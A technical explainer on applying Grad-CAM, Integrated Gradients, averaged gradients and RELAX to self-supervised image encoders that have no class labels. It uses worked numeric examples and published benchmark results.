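# Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM for Self-Supervised Encoders: Attribution without Class Labels

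## What Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients compute, and what the class label supplies

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a neural network's output. For an image, the result is usually a heatmap, a grid of numbers laid over the picture in which high values mark the regions that contributed most. Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) and Integrated Gradients are two widely used attribution methods. Both were designed mainly for classifiers, networks that turn an image into one score per class, such as "dog" or "fire engine". Both methods differentiate one of these scores, Grad-CAM with respect to activations inside a convolutional network and Integrated Gradients with respect to the input.

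Many vision networks produce no class scores. An encoder is a network f that turns an input x into a vector f(x) of D numbers, called the embedding of x. Each number is a coordinate of the embedding. Engineers use embeddings to find similar images, to group images, or as the input to a small classifier for a later task. An encoder has no class label to indicate which of the D coordinates a heatmap should explain. Much of the research on attribution for encoders is therefore about what to differentiate in place of a class score, and different choices can give different heatmaps for the same image and network.

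### Encoders trained without labels

Self-supervised learning trains an encoder on unlabelled data, using a task built from the data itself. For images, the task is often to produce matching outputs for two altered copies of the same picture. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, which crops, recolours and blurs each image in two random ways and trains the encoder to make the two resulting vectors more similar to each other than to the vectors of other images. SwAV, from *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments* (Caron, Misra and colleagues, 2020), assigns each altered copy to learned cluster centres and trains the encoder to predict one copy's assignment from the other copy's vector. DINO, from *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron,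 Touvron and colleagues, 2021), trains a "student" network to match the output of a "teacher" network on different crops of the same image. The teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's.

After training, people usually use a different vector from the one that entered the loss. SimCLR places a small network, the projection head, between the embedding and the loss, and Chen and colleagues discard this head once training ends. With the convolutional network ResNet-50 as encoder, this leaves an embedding of 2,048 coordinates. DINO also keeps the output from before its projection head. That output has 2,048 coordinates for ResNet-50 and 384 or 768 for the paper's vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) credits DINO with preparing the way for several later encoders, including its direct successor,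 DINOv2.

These embeddings hold a good deal of information about object classes, even though the encoders were trained without class labels. The information is spread over coordinates that have no names. Researchers usually test for it with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained with labels on top of the frozen encoder. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a linear probe on DINO's ResNet-50 embedding reaches 75.3% accuracy, compared with 79.3% for a ResNet-50 trained with labels from the start.

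### Class activation mapping

Grad-CAM grew out of an older and simpler method, class activation mapping or CAM. Each channel of a convolutional layer produces a feature map, a grid of activations that keeps the rough layout of the image. Write $A^k$ for the map of channel k and $A^k_{ij}$ for its value at row i and column j. Global average pooling replaces each map by its mean, so that every channel yields one number. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, considered classifiers that pool their last feature maps in this way and then apply a single linear layer. If a map has Z positions and $w^c_k$ is the linear layer's weight from channel k to class c, the class score (leaving out a constant) is

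$$S^c = \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

All that happens between the two expressions is a change in the order of summation. The bracket on the right has one value per grid position, and the class score is the mean of those values. The grid of bracketed values is the CAM heatmap, and it divides the score exactly among the positions. (Zhou and colleagues pool by summing instead of averaging, which changes only the scale.)

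A small example shows the arithmetic, and the same numbers will serve for the other methods. Take a 2×2 grid, with positions in the order top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right, and two feature maps:

- $A^1 = (8, 0, 0, 0)$
- $A^2 = (0, 4, 2, 6)$

Pooling gives the means 2 and 3, so the embedding is (2, 3). Suppose a classifier on top of it has two classes, "cat" with weights (1, −1) and "dog" with weights (−1, 1). The cat score is 2 − 3 = −1. The cat map is $A^1 - A^2 = (8, -4, -2, -6)$, whose mean is also −1, as the formula implies. The dog map has the same entries with opposite signs. The two maps differ only because each class applies different weights to the same two feature maps.

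CAM needs the pooling layer and the single linear layer. To apply it to the classifiers AlexNet, VGGnet and GoogLeNet, Zhou and colleagues removed the layers after the last convolutions they wanted to keep, added a new convolutional layer with pooling, and retrained the networks. In most cases this lowered classification accuracy by one or two percentage points. They also tried the method on datasets for which the network had no class layer. For these they trained a linear classifier on the pooled features to get the weights, so these weights also came from labels.

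### Grad-CAM, step by step

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) replaced the linear layer's weights with gradients, which can be computed for any differentiable network.

1. Choose a class c and take its score $y^c$, before the softmax function that turns scores into probabilities.
2. Compute the gradient of that score with respect to every activation in a convolutional layer, normally the last one.
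3. Average the gradient over the positions of each feature map. The average is the channel weight:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

4. Multiply each map by its channel weight and add up the results.
5. Set negative values to zero with the function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0):

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big).$$

The result is a coarse grid, 14×14 for VGG and AlexNet, which software then enlarges to the size of the image. Selvaraju and colleagues use the ReLU to set negative values to zero, reasoning that these values probably belong to other classes. When they left the ReLU out, the error in locating the object named by the top prediction rose from 59.65% to 74.98% on ImageNet.

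For a network of the CAM type, Grad-CAM produces the CAM map with negative values removed, up to a constant factor. Each activation enters the score through a mean over Z positions, so the gradient at every position of map k is $w^c_k/Z$, and the average of these gradients is also $w^c_k/Z$. In the example Z is 4, and the cat class has channel weights (1/4, −1/4). Grad-CAM gives (2, 0, 0, 0) for the cat and (0, 1, 0.5, 1.5) for the dog. These are 1/4 of (8, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 2, 6), the two CAM maps with negative values removed. The factor disappears when software rescales the heatmap for display. The cat heatmap has a bright square even though the cat score is negative, because ReLU removes the evidence against the class.

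In other networks, the averaging in step 3 loses information. Draelos and Carin (2020) analyse this problem in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. Suppose a map has two positions, both with activation 2, and the network connects them to the score with weights 3 and −1. Their contributions are 6 and −2. Grad-CAM averages the weights to 1 and produces (2, 2), which wrongly shows the second position raising the score. HiResCAM recovers 6 and −2 because it multiplies activations by gradients at each position without averaging the gradients first. Many convolutional encoders, including SimCLR's ResNet-50, pool their last feature maps, which makes the gradient the same at every position of a map, so averaging it at that layer loses no information.

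### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients assigns a number to each input feature, such as a pixel, and works for any network with usable gradients, whether or not it has feature maps. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, motivate the method with a weakness of ordinary gradients. For example, the function F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so an attribution based on that gradient would give x no credit, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

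Their remedy is to add up gradients along a path. The path starts at a baseline input x′, an uninformative input such as a black image, and runs in a straight line to the actual input x. The attribution of feature i is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

The network receives the baseline at t = 0, the real input at t = 1, and a blend of the two in between. For a photograph and a black baseline, the blends are darker versions of the photograph. In the one-variable example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. The integral is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1. In practice, a computer evaluates the gradient at a finite number of points along the path, and Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 evaluations are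 enough.

That the attribution came out as exactly 1 is no accident. Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, which means that the attributions sum to the change in the output between baseline and input:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

This is the fundamental theorem of calculus applied to a path, and it holds for any scalar-valued function that is differentiable almost everywhere. The attributions in the heatmap therefore sum to the difference between the function's output at the input and at the baseline. For a classifier with a black image as the baseline, this difference is easy to interpret because a black image usually gets a class score near zero, so the attributions sum to roughly the score itself. An encoder also maps a black image to an embedding, but there is no general reason to expect that embedding to be zero or neutral.

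Integrated Gradients is also linear, meaning that the attributions for a weighted sum of two functions are the same weighted sum of each function's attributions. We can therefore identify exactly what the class contributed.

### What is missing when there is no class

Both methods explain a single number, called the target here, which is F in Integrated Gradients and $y^c$ in Grad-CAM. When the target is a class score, each feature map receives one gradient and each pixel one attribution. An embedding with D coordinates gives D gradients per feature map and D attributions per pixel. The embedding's derivatives form the Jacobian, a matrix with one row per coordinate and one column per activation or input feature. A heatmap shows only one value per position, so producing one requires combining the rows.

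When a linear classifier sits on top of an encoder, the classifier combines them. Its score is $y^c = \sum_d w^c_d f_d(x)$ plus a constant, where $f_d(x)$ is coordinate d of the embedding, and therefore

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \sum_d w^c_d \, \frac{\partial f_d}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

Without labels, we can still compute all the encoder derivatives on the right, but we don't have the weights $w^c_d$, which come from the labels.

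For an encoder that ends in global average pooling, this loss is nearly total. Coordinate d is the mean of feature map d, so its gradient is 1/Z at every position of that map and zero on every other map in the layer. These values are the same for every image and would be the same in an untrained network, so they contain no information about which feature maps matter. In the example, coordinate 1 gives the channel weights (1/4, 0) and the heatmap (2, 0, 0, 0), while coordinate 2 gives (0, 1/4) and (0, 1, 0.5, 1.5). These heatmaps happen to equal those of the cat and the dog, but only because the two feature maps don't overlap. With 2,048 overlapping maps, a class heatmap mixes many of them in proportions that no single coordinate can reproduce.

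The same is true of Integrated Gradients. Assume for simplicity that the black image has the embedding (0, 0). The attributions for coordinate 1 then sum to 2, and those for coordinate 2 sum to 3. By linearity, the attributions for "cat" are the first set minus the second, and they sum to −1. Each set is a complete and correct explanation of its coordinate, and the classifier supplies the subtraction that combines them into an explanation of "cat".

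One could still explain a single coordinate of the embedding, but there is no principled way to choose which one, as Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) argue in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*. They compare an encoder with an imagined model that predicts a prostate cancer patient's risk of death with and without treatment. A doctor knows what each output means and can ask for an explanation of either one, or of the difference between them, which is the effect of the treatment. The coordinates of an embedding do not correspond to any quantity the user knows, so neither a single coordinate nor the difference between two is an obvious thing to explain.

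The training loss may not single out any axes either. SimCLR's loss depends on the projected vectors only through the cosines of the angles between them. Rotating all the vectors together changes their coordinates but preserves these angles, so the loss stays the same. The axes are somewhat more meaningful in the embedding before the projection head, where each coordinate is the mean of one feature map. But nothing identifies what each feature map represents, so a user learns very little from knowing that coordinate 1,207 is large.

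Grad-CAM can run on an encoder that has no classification layer. Liao, Gao and Zhang (2023) argue otherwise in *Feature Activation Map*. They write out the chain rule for a class score, find the classifier's weights in every gradient, and conclude that the whole family of CAM methods depends on a classification layer. Their calculation is correct, but it applies only when the target is a class score. Selvaraju and colleagues state that the score $y^c$ "could be any differentiable activation", and they used the log-probability of a whole caption and the score of an answer to a question about a picture. A coordinate of an embedding is also differentiable, as is the cosine similarity between two embeddings. Grad-CAM will produce a heatmap for any of these targets, but an encoder provides no reason to prefer one over another.

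The choice of target changes the heatmap even when the outputs have names. In one example from Selvaraju and colleagues, a network answers a question about the colour of a fire hydrant. With the same image and network, the heatmap covers the red lower part of the hydrant when the target is "red", the yellow cap when it is "yellow", and the whole hydrant when it is "yellow and red". A person can judge whether each heatmap is sensible by checking that it covers the parts with the named colours, but can't do this when the target has no name.

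Any substitute for the class score must replace the weights $w^c_d$. One option is to weight all coordinates equally, and another is to weight all feature maps equally. Crabbé and van der Schaar use the embedding itself as the weights. Other proposals use a second image, a group of reference images or a newly trained classifier.

### Scores for comparing heatmaps

Comparing such substitutes requires evaluating their heatmaps. Most of the metrics are localisation scores, which measure how well a heatmap overlaps objects that people marked in the image. For example, the marked object for the dog heatmap (0, 4, 2, 6) might fill the bottom row of the grid.

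**Pointing game.** Zhang and colleagues introduced this test in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016). A heatmap is a hit if its highest point lies on a marked object of the chosen category. The score is the share of hits over many images. The highest value here is 6, at the bottom right, so this is a hit. The original test gives the method a category in advance, but with an encoder there is no category to give, so the evaluator has to decide which marked objects count.

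**Relevance rank** is the fraction of the heatmap's M highest pixels that fall inside the marked area, where M is the number of pixels in that area. *A clinically motivated self-supervised approach for content-based image retrieval* (2022) applies this score to an encoder for CT scans, with the outline of the liver as the marked area. In the grid, M is 2 and the two highest values are 6 and 4. Only the 6 is in the bottom row, so the score is 0.5.

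**Relevance mass** is the share of the total attribution inside the marked area, as *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) defines it. Here it is (2 + 6)/12, or about 0.67. Unlike the rank score, it depends on the size of the values as well as their order.

The rank and mass scores both come from *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras et al., 2020), which tested attribution methods on computer-generated scenes. Its results are a useful baseline for encoders. On questions that the network answered correctly, Integrated Gradients had a mean rank score of 0.53. The best method tested, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network one layer at a time, had 0.72. Even with a known answer as the target, Integrated Gradients placed only about half of its top pixels in the marked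 area.

A low localisation score can result from a faulty attribution method or from a network that relies on an object's surroundings. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the second possibility with a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which Integrated Gradients also highlighted the leaf. If the network did use the leaf, highlighting it is correct but still lowers the score. The researchers found no empirical test that could distinguish a faulty attribution method from a network that behaves oddly. The concern is greater for self-supervised encoders, because they were not trained to recognise the marked object and their embeddings may describe the background as fully as the foreground.

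**Sparseness.** This score needs no marked objects. It measures how far the attribution concentrates on a few positions, commonly with the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. Sort the n absolute values from smallest to largest, call them $v_1, \dots, v_n$, and compute

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (2i - n - 1)\,v_i}{n\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i}.$$

A heatmap of n values scores 0 if they are all equal and 1 − 1/n, the maximum, if only one is non-zero. The dog heatmap scores 20/48, or about 0.42, and the cat heatmap (8, 0, 0, 0) scores 0.75. Sparse heatmaps are easier to read, but they can be wrong. The cat heatmap is the sparser of the two, and it misses the object in the bottom row.

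## Averaging the gradients of all embedding coordinates

The simplest substitute for the class weights $w^c_d$ gives every coordinate the same weight, 1/D. Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2023), in *RELAX*, used this substitute as a baseline for a masking method of their own. They compute one gradient map per coordinate, which shows how much a small change in each pixel would change that coordinate, and take the mean of the D maps:

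$$S = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\nabla_x f_d(x).$$

Differentiation is linear, so the mean of the gradients is also the gradient of the mean:

$$S = \nabla_x\, m(x), \qquad m(x) = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} f_d(x).$$

The target is therefore the mean of the embedding's coordinates, which is 2.5 for the embedding (2, 3) in the two-map example. A single backward pass through the network gives S without computing the D separate maps.

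In an encoder that ends in global average pooling, m is the mean activation over all feature maps and positions of the last layer. ResNet-50 applies a ReLU just before pooling, so these activations are never negative, and m measures how strongly the layer responds overall. The heatmap shows which pixels would raise or lower that response. This is reasonable to ask about, but it is a different question from what distinguishes the image from other images. Doubling every coordinate doubles m but doesn't change the embedding's direction or its cosine similarity to any other embedding.

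Wickstrøm and colleagues also average two refinements of the plain gradient. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image several times and averages the resulting gradient maps. This averaging is also linear, so the mean of the D SmoothGrad maps is the SmoothGrad map of the mean coordinate m. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero whenever the backward pass goes through a ReLU. This step is not linear, so the mean of the D guided maps generally differs from the guided map of m. Suppose two coordinates send gradients of 3 and −1 to the same ReLU. Averaging first gives 1, which guided backpropagation leaves unchanged. Setting the −1 to zero first and then averaging gives 1.5.

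The journal version of *RELAX* adds Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM as baseline methods, both with equally weighted coordinates. When the target is the mean coordinate m, by completeness, the Integrated Gradients attributions sum to the change in m between the baseline input and the image. Grad-CAM at the last layer gives every feature map the same weight, 1/(DZ), which is 1/8 in the example. The heatmap is then (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.75), which is proportional to $A^1 + A^2 = (8, 4, 2, 6)$.

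### Cancellation, and other ways to combine coordinates

Coordinates can respond to the same pixel in opposite directions. Suppose brightening a pixel raises coordinate 1 by 0.5 and lowers coordinate 2 by 0.5. The embedding moves from (2, 3) to (2.5, 2.5), but its mean stays at 2.5, so the averaged gradient at this pixel is zero. The heatmap then gives this pixel the same value as one that has no effect on the embedding.

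Bertolini, Clevert and Montanari (2022), in *Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations*, identify this risk and propose alternatives. They treat each coordinate as if it were a separate output of the network and compute its attribution map at some chosen layer. That gives one map per channel for every coordinate. They combine the channels first, which leaves one map per coordinate, and then combine the coordinates into a single heatmap. At each of these two stages they consider three ways to combine a set of values:

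- the mean
- the mean of the absolute values
- the variance

All three weight the coordinates equally, in the sense that swapping any two coordinates leaves the heatmap unchanged. With the mean at the second stage and plain gradients at the input, the procedure reduces to the averaged gradient, apart from how it combines colour channels. The absolute value and the variance aren't linear, so they do not give the gradient of the mean coordinate, and they require a backward pass for every coordinate, or 2,048 passes for a ResNet-50 embedding.

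Bertolini and colleagues illustrate the difference with the values {−1, 1, 0, 0}. Their mean is 0, the same as for four zeros. The mean absolute value is 0.5 and the variance is 2/3, so both distinguish these values from four zeros. For {1, 1, 1, 0}, the mean is 3/4 but the variance is only 1/4. The variance is higher at positions where the coordinates differ from one another and low at positions that affect nearly all of them alike.

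To find the features that dominate an embedding, they recommend using absolute values over channels and variance over coordinates, or the reverse. Absolute values at both stages help to find features that the embedding has *not* captured. The mean at both stages keeps the signs, so they think it may be useful when a later task has weights that can be combined with the coordinate maps. Variance at both stages often produces too sparse a map.

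In the two-map example, multiplying activations by gradients and then taking the mean over coordinates gives (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.75), scaled so that the largest value is 1. With absolute values over channels and variance over coordinates, the result is roughly (1, 0.25, 0.06, 0.56). The positions rank in the same order, but the variance heatmap is more concentrated on the top left.

Some evidence suggests that such heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. Bertolini and colleagues measured how much the heatmap of a photograph differs from the heatmap of random noise, and called the average difference the noise score. They then replaced the weights of a ResNet-18 classifier with random numbers, one layer at a time. Versions that classified more accurately tended to have higher noise scores, with a rank correlation of 0.91. However, a heatmap can differ from that of noise without highlighting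 the right regions, and they did not compare their heatmaps with marked objects.

### The result depends on the coordinate axes

Equal weighting has a deeper problem, which would remain even if no gradients cancelled: its result depends on the choice of coordinate axes. Rotating every embedding by a quarter turn changes (a, b) to (−b, a), so (2, 3) becomes (−3, 2). Rotation preserves lengths and cosine similarities, so a search for similar images returns the same results. A linear probe can reach the same accuracy by rotating its weights, and SimCLR's training loss can stay the same because the first layer of the projection head can undo the rotation.

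The rotation changes the heatmap. The new first coordinate is the negative of the old second coordinate, and the new second coordinate is the old first. Adding them with equal weights gives $A^1 - A^2 = (8, -4, -2, -6)$, which becomes (8, 0, 0, 0) after ReLU. Before the rotation, the heatmap was (8, 4, 2, 6). Three of the four positions drop to zero, even though the rotated embedding carries the same information.

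The new heatmap is identical to the earlier one for the "cat" class. A suitable rotation can turn the mean coordinate into a multiple of any weighted sum of the original coordinates, so every linear class score is, up to scale and an added constant, the mean coordinate of some rotated copy of the encoder. Weighting the coordinates equally still favors one direction in the embedding space, and that direction depends on the choice of axes.

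The variance also changes under rotation. Rotating the embedding (2, 3) by 45 degrees gives about (−0.71, 3.54). At every position in the example, the two coordinates then have attributions of equal size, so the recommended combination of absolute values and variance gives a heatmap of zeros. The sum of the squared derivatives over all coordinates does not change under rotation, because it is the squared length of a column of the Jacobian. It also avoids cancellation, but neither Wickstrøm and colleagues nor Bertolini and colleagues test it.

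One defence of equal weighting is that some embeddings do have preferred axes. A ReLU acts on each coordinate separately and never outputs a negative number, so it could not have produced the rotated embedding (−3, 2). The pooled features of ResNet-50 are averages of ReLU outputs, and Wickstrøm and colleagues assume non-negative coordinates in their analysis of these encoders. This defence therefore applies to the ResNet-50 embeddings of SimCLR, SwAV and DINO if they are taken before the projection head. It doesn't apply to SimCLR's projected vectors, which come from a linear layer, or to the classification token of a vision transformer, which *REPEAT* (Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues, 2024) uses as that network's embedding.

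Even for ResNet-50, the reply gives a reason to treat each channel as a unit, but no reason to think that all 2,048 units matter equally for a given image. Wickstrøm and colleagues make the related point in *RELAX* that many coordinates may contain no relevant information about the input, and that including the explanations for those coordinates in the average adds noise.

### How RELAX works

RELAX compares whole embeddings instead of individual coordinates. It covers parts of an image at random and measures how much the embedding's direction changes. If it barely changes, the parts still visible probably contained what mattered.

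1. Draw a 7×7 grid of zeros and ones at random. Enlarge it smoothly to 256×256 and cut out a random 224×224 window. The result is a mask M with soft edges and values between 0 and 1.
2. Multiply the image by the mask, which darkens the covered areas to black, and compute the embedding $\bar h_n$ of the masked image.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between $\bar h_n$ and the original embedding h.
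4. Repeat this for N masks, and score each pixel by the average similarity, weighted by how visible the pixel was:

$$\bar R_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{h\cdot \bar h_n}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert \bar h_n\rVert}\,M_{ij}(n).$$

Four masks, each hiding one position, are enough to show the arithmetic on the 2×2 grid. We assume that hiding a position sets both feature maps to zero there. Hiding the top left changes the embedding from (2, 3) to (0, 3), and the similarity is 0.83. Hiding the top right, bottom left and bottom right gives similarities of 0.98, 1.00 and 0.94. The score of a position is the average similarity over the three masks that leave it visible. The published code likewise divides by the total visibility of each pixel. In the same order, starting from the top left, the scores are 0.973, 0.924, 0.919 and 0.936.

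The top left scores highest, followed by the bottom right, the same order as in (8, 4, 2, 6). All four scores are high, so only their differences are informative. Rotating the embeddings doesn't change the scores, because RELAX uses the coordinates only to compute cosines. RELAX also needs no gradients. Wickstrøm and colleagues applied it to histograms of oriented gradients, an older, hand-designed way of describing an image by the directions of its edges.

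RELAX uses cosine similarity, so it ignores changes in the embedding's length. Wickstrøm and colleagues tried Euclidean distance instead on 100 images, and the pointing game score for SimCLR on one dataset fell from 88.7% to 34.7%. They take this as a sign that direction matters more than length. However, distance grows as two embeddings become less alike, and they don't explain how they converted it into a similarity. If they didn't change its sign, the method would give the wrong pixels high scores.

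Black masks raise another concern because an encoder never saw such images in training. Replacing the black areas with random noise changed SimCLR's pointing game score only slightly, from 85.2% to 84.3%.

The number of masks determines how precise the scores are. Wickstrøm and colleagues prove that the error at a pixel stays below t with probability at least 1 − δ if

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}.$$

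They use 3,000 masks and state that this keeps the error below 0.01 with probability 0.99. Their formula requires about 26,500 masks for that, and 3,000 masks guarantee only that the error is below about 0.03 with the same probability. This probably matters little in practice, because the error they estimated on ten images was much lower than the bound, and repeating the experiments with new masks hardly changed the results.

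### The uncertainty estimate

RELAX also estimates the uncertainty of each pixel's score by averaging the squared differences between each mask's similarity and that score, using the same visibility weights. A variant, U-RELAX, sets a pixel's score to zero if its uncertainty exceeds a threshold, which in the main experiments is the image's median uncertainty.

This filter can remove the wrong pixels. In the four-mask example, the uncertainties are about 0.0005, 0.0047, 0.0040 and 0.0055. The median threshold keeps the top left and the bottom left, even though the bottom left is the least important position, and deletes the bottom right, the second most important. Four masks are far too few for a real estimate, but the example shows that a pixel can be important even when its score has a large spread.

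*REPEAT*, which shares its first author with *RELAX*, raises the same objection. If any pixel with a score above 2 counts as important, a pixel with a score of 5.6 ± 1.2 is certainly important, even though its score is less certain than one of 5.6 ± 0.1. REPEAT runs RELAX ten times with new masks, marks each pixel as important or unimportant in each run, and bases its uncertainty estimate on how consistently the pixel is marked.

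Wickstrøm and colleagues then tested whether uncertainty rises on unfamiliar data by comparing satellite images with ordinary photographs, using a ResNet-50 trained with labels. A score of 1 means the satellite images always received higher uncertainty than the photographs, and 0.5 is chance. REPEAT scored 1.000 and RELAX scored 0.000, because RELAX gave the satellite images lower uncertainty. RELAX's uncertainty estimates are therefore much less trustworthy than its importance scores.

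### How averaged gradients compare with RELAX

The main experiments in *RELAX* use three ResNet-50 encoders trained on ImageNet, one with labels, one with SimCLR and one with SwAV. Wickstrøm and colleagues drew 1,000 images each from PASCAL VOC and MS COCO, two photo collections in which people have marked the objects. They merged all the marked objects in an image into one area, so a hit in the pointing game means the highest-scoring pixel lies on any of them.

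These are the results for SimCLR, in percent:

| Method | Pointing game, VOC | Pointing game, COCO | Relevance rank, VOC | Relevance rank, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged gradients | 75.9 | 59.9 | 53.6 | 41.2 |
| Smoothed | 75.9 | 60.1 | 53.4 | 41.1 |
| Guided | 73.3 | 58.4 | 53.0 | 40.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 48.2 | 32.9 | 47.2 | 31.9 |
| Grad-CAM, equal weights | 57.0 | 47.7 | 50.7 | 37.5 |
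| RELAX | 85.2 | 68.7 | 69.8 | 54.2 |
| U-RELAX | 85.0 | 68.6 | 63.3 | 50.7 |

The preprint (Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues, 2021) has the VOC and COCO headings the other way round, so it lists the scores of 68.7 and 59.9 under VOC. The journal's order is more likely to be right, because RELAX also scored higher on VOC than on COCO for every encoder when Møller, Igel and colleagues (2024) reran it in *Finding NEM-U*.

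RELAX scores about nine percentage points higher than the averaged gradient in the pointing game, and its lead in relevance rank is larger. The smoothed and guided variants also score below RELAX. With the encoder trained on labels, the pointing-game lead on VOC is smaller, with 86.6% for RELAX and 82.8% for the averaged gradient. The averaged gradient thus falls further behind RELAX on the two encoders trained without labels, where a substitute for the class score is most needed.

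RELAX may lead partly because its heatmaps are smooth, and a smooth heatmap is less likely to peak at a stray pixel. But smoothness can't be the whole explanation, because Grad-CAM also produces a coarse, smooth heatmap for ResNet-50 and scores well below the averaged gradient here.

The scores are harder to judge in absolute terms. A random heatmap's expected relevance rank equals the fraction of the image that the marked area covers. Wickstrøm and colleagues do not report this fraction, and merging all the objects makes it larger. The averaged gradient's 53.6% on VOC may therefore be only modestly better than chance.

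The averaged gradient does much worse on vision transformers. For a transformer trained with labels, its pointing game score on VOC is 46.2%, compared with 85.2% for RELAX. For a masked autoencoder, a transformer trained to reconstruct hidden patches of an image, the scores are 28.3% and 74.9%. These networks lack the preferred axes that a ReLU provides, so the drop fits the rotation argument.

The layer normalisation at the end of a standard vision transformer may also be a more specific cause. It subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and then rescales and shifts each coordinate by learned amounts. If the learned scales were all equal, the mean coordinate would be the same for every image and its gradient would be zero everywhere. With unequal scales, the averaged gradient comes only from the differences between them. Wickstrøm and colleagues do not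 specify whether they took the embedding after this step, so it is unclear how much it contributed.

None of the baselines in *RELAX* uses the label-free method of Crabbé and van der Schaar, which weights each coordinate by its value in the embedding. Møller and colleagues cite *RELAX* as evidence that the label-free method performs worse, but that evidence is about weighting all coordinates equally. Their own experiments do include label-free baselines.

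Wickstrøm and colleagues also asked 13 people to choose the best of six heatmaps for each of ten VOC images. RELAX received 79 of the 130 votes, U-RELAX 29, plain gradients 9, guided gradients 8, smoothed gradients 4, and a heatmap of random noise 1. Some participants said they preferred heatmaps that covered objects to those that followed edges.

The study was small, and most participants came from one country and a narrow age range. They also had to choose a heatmap even when they disagreed with all six. A more basic limitation is that they chose the heatmap that best matched how they would explain the important content of the image, which requires no knowledge of the encoder. A heatmap that correctly showed the encoder relying on edges or background would do badly, as it would on localisation scores.

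The last test, monotonicity, is meant to measure whether highlighted pixels affect a network's output. It correlates the size of the attributions with a classifier's uncertainty as parts of the image are removed. For SimCLR, RELAX scores 20.2%, U-RELAX 22.9% and the averaged gradient 14.8%. But the classifier is AlexNet, a separate network trained with labels, so the score shows whether the pixels affect AlexNet's output, which they could do without affecting the encoder's embedding.

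Equally weighted Grad-CAM does surprisingly well on this test. It scores 18.6% for SimCLR, higher than all the other gradient baselines, and it beats RELAX by 19.6% to 18.3% for the encoder trained with labels. With VGG13 as the classifier, RELAX scores higher than Grad-CAM for all three encoders, and Grad-CAM scores higher than the averaged gradient. Although these heatmaps locate objects poorly in the pointing game, they are better than pixel gradients at picking out regions that a classifier uses.

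## Averaging the feature maps

When an encoder ends in global average pooling, Grad-CAM with equally weighted coordinates doesn't need gradients. All channels have the same weight, so the heatmap is the plain average of the feature maps, which the network computes in the forward pass.

### Why Grad-CAM reduces to an average

The mean coordinate m of such an encoder is the mean activation over all D feature maps and Z grid positions, so its gradient is

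$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{1}{DZ}$$

for every map and every position. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the positions of each map, which leaves it unchanged, so every channel weight is also 1/(DZ). If the activations come out of a ReLU, none of them is negative and Grad-CAM's own ReLU has nothing to remove. The heatmap is

$$L = \frac{1}{DZ}\sum_k A^k = \frac{1}{Z}\,\bar A, \qquad \bar A = \frac{1}{D}\sum_k A^k.$$

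For a ResNet-50 with 2,048 feature maps on a 7×7 grid, each weight is always 1/100,352, so the image and training affect the heatmap only through the activations.

In the two-map example, the mean map $\bar A$ is half of (8, 4, 2, 6), or (4, 2, 1, 3). Its average over the four positions is 2.5, the mean coordinate m. The mean map therefore divides m exactly among the positions, as CAM divides a class score.

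Max pooling gives the same weights. It passes the whole gradient 1/D to the largest activation in each map and nothing to the others, so the average over the Z positions is again 1/(DZ).

### When the weights differ

The result no longer holds if a projection head follows the pooling and the target is the mean of the head's P outputs. For a linear head with weight matrix W, the channel weight becomes

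$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{PZ}\sum_{p=1}^{P} W_{pk}.$$

Suppose the head turns the embedding $(h_1, h_2)$ into $(2h_1 - h_2, -h_2)$. The mean output is $h_1 - h_2$, the channel weights are (1/4, −1/4), and Grad-CAM produces the "cat" heatmap (2, 0, 0, 0). SimCLR's head has a ReLU between two linear layers, so the channel weights also depend on which hidden units are active for the image. Differing between channels doesn't make these weights informative, because SimCLR's loss stays the same when the projected vectors rotate, so their mean coordinate corresponds to an arbitrary direction.

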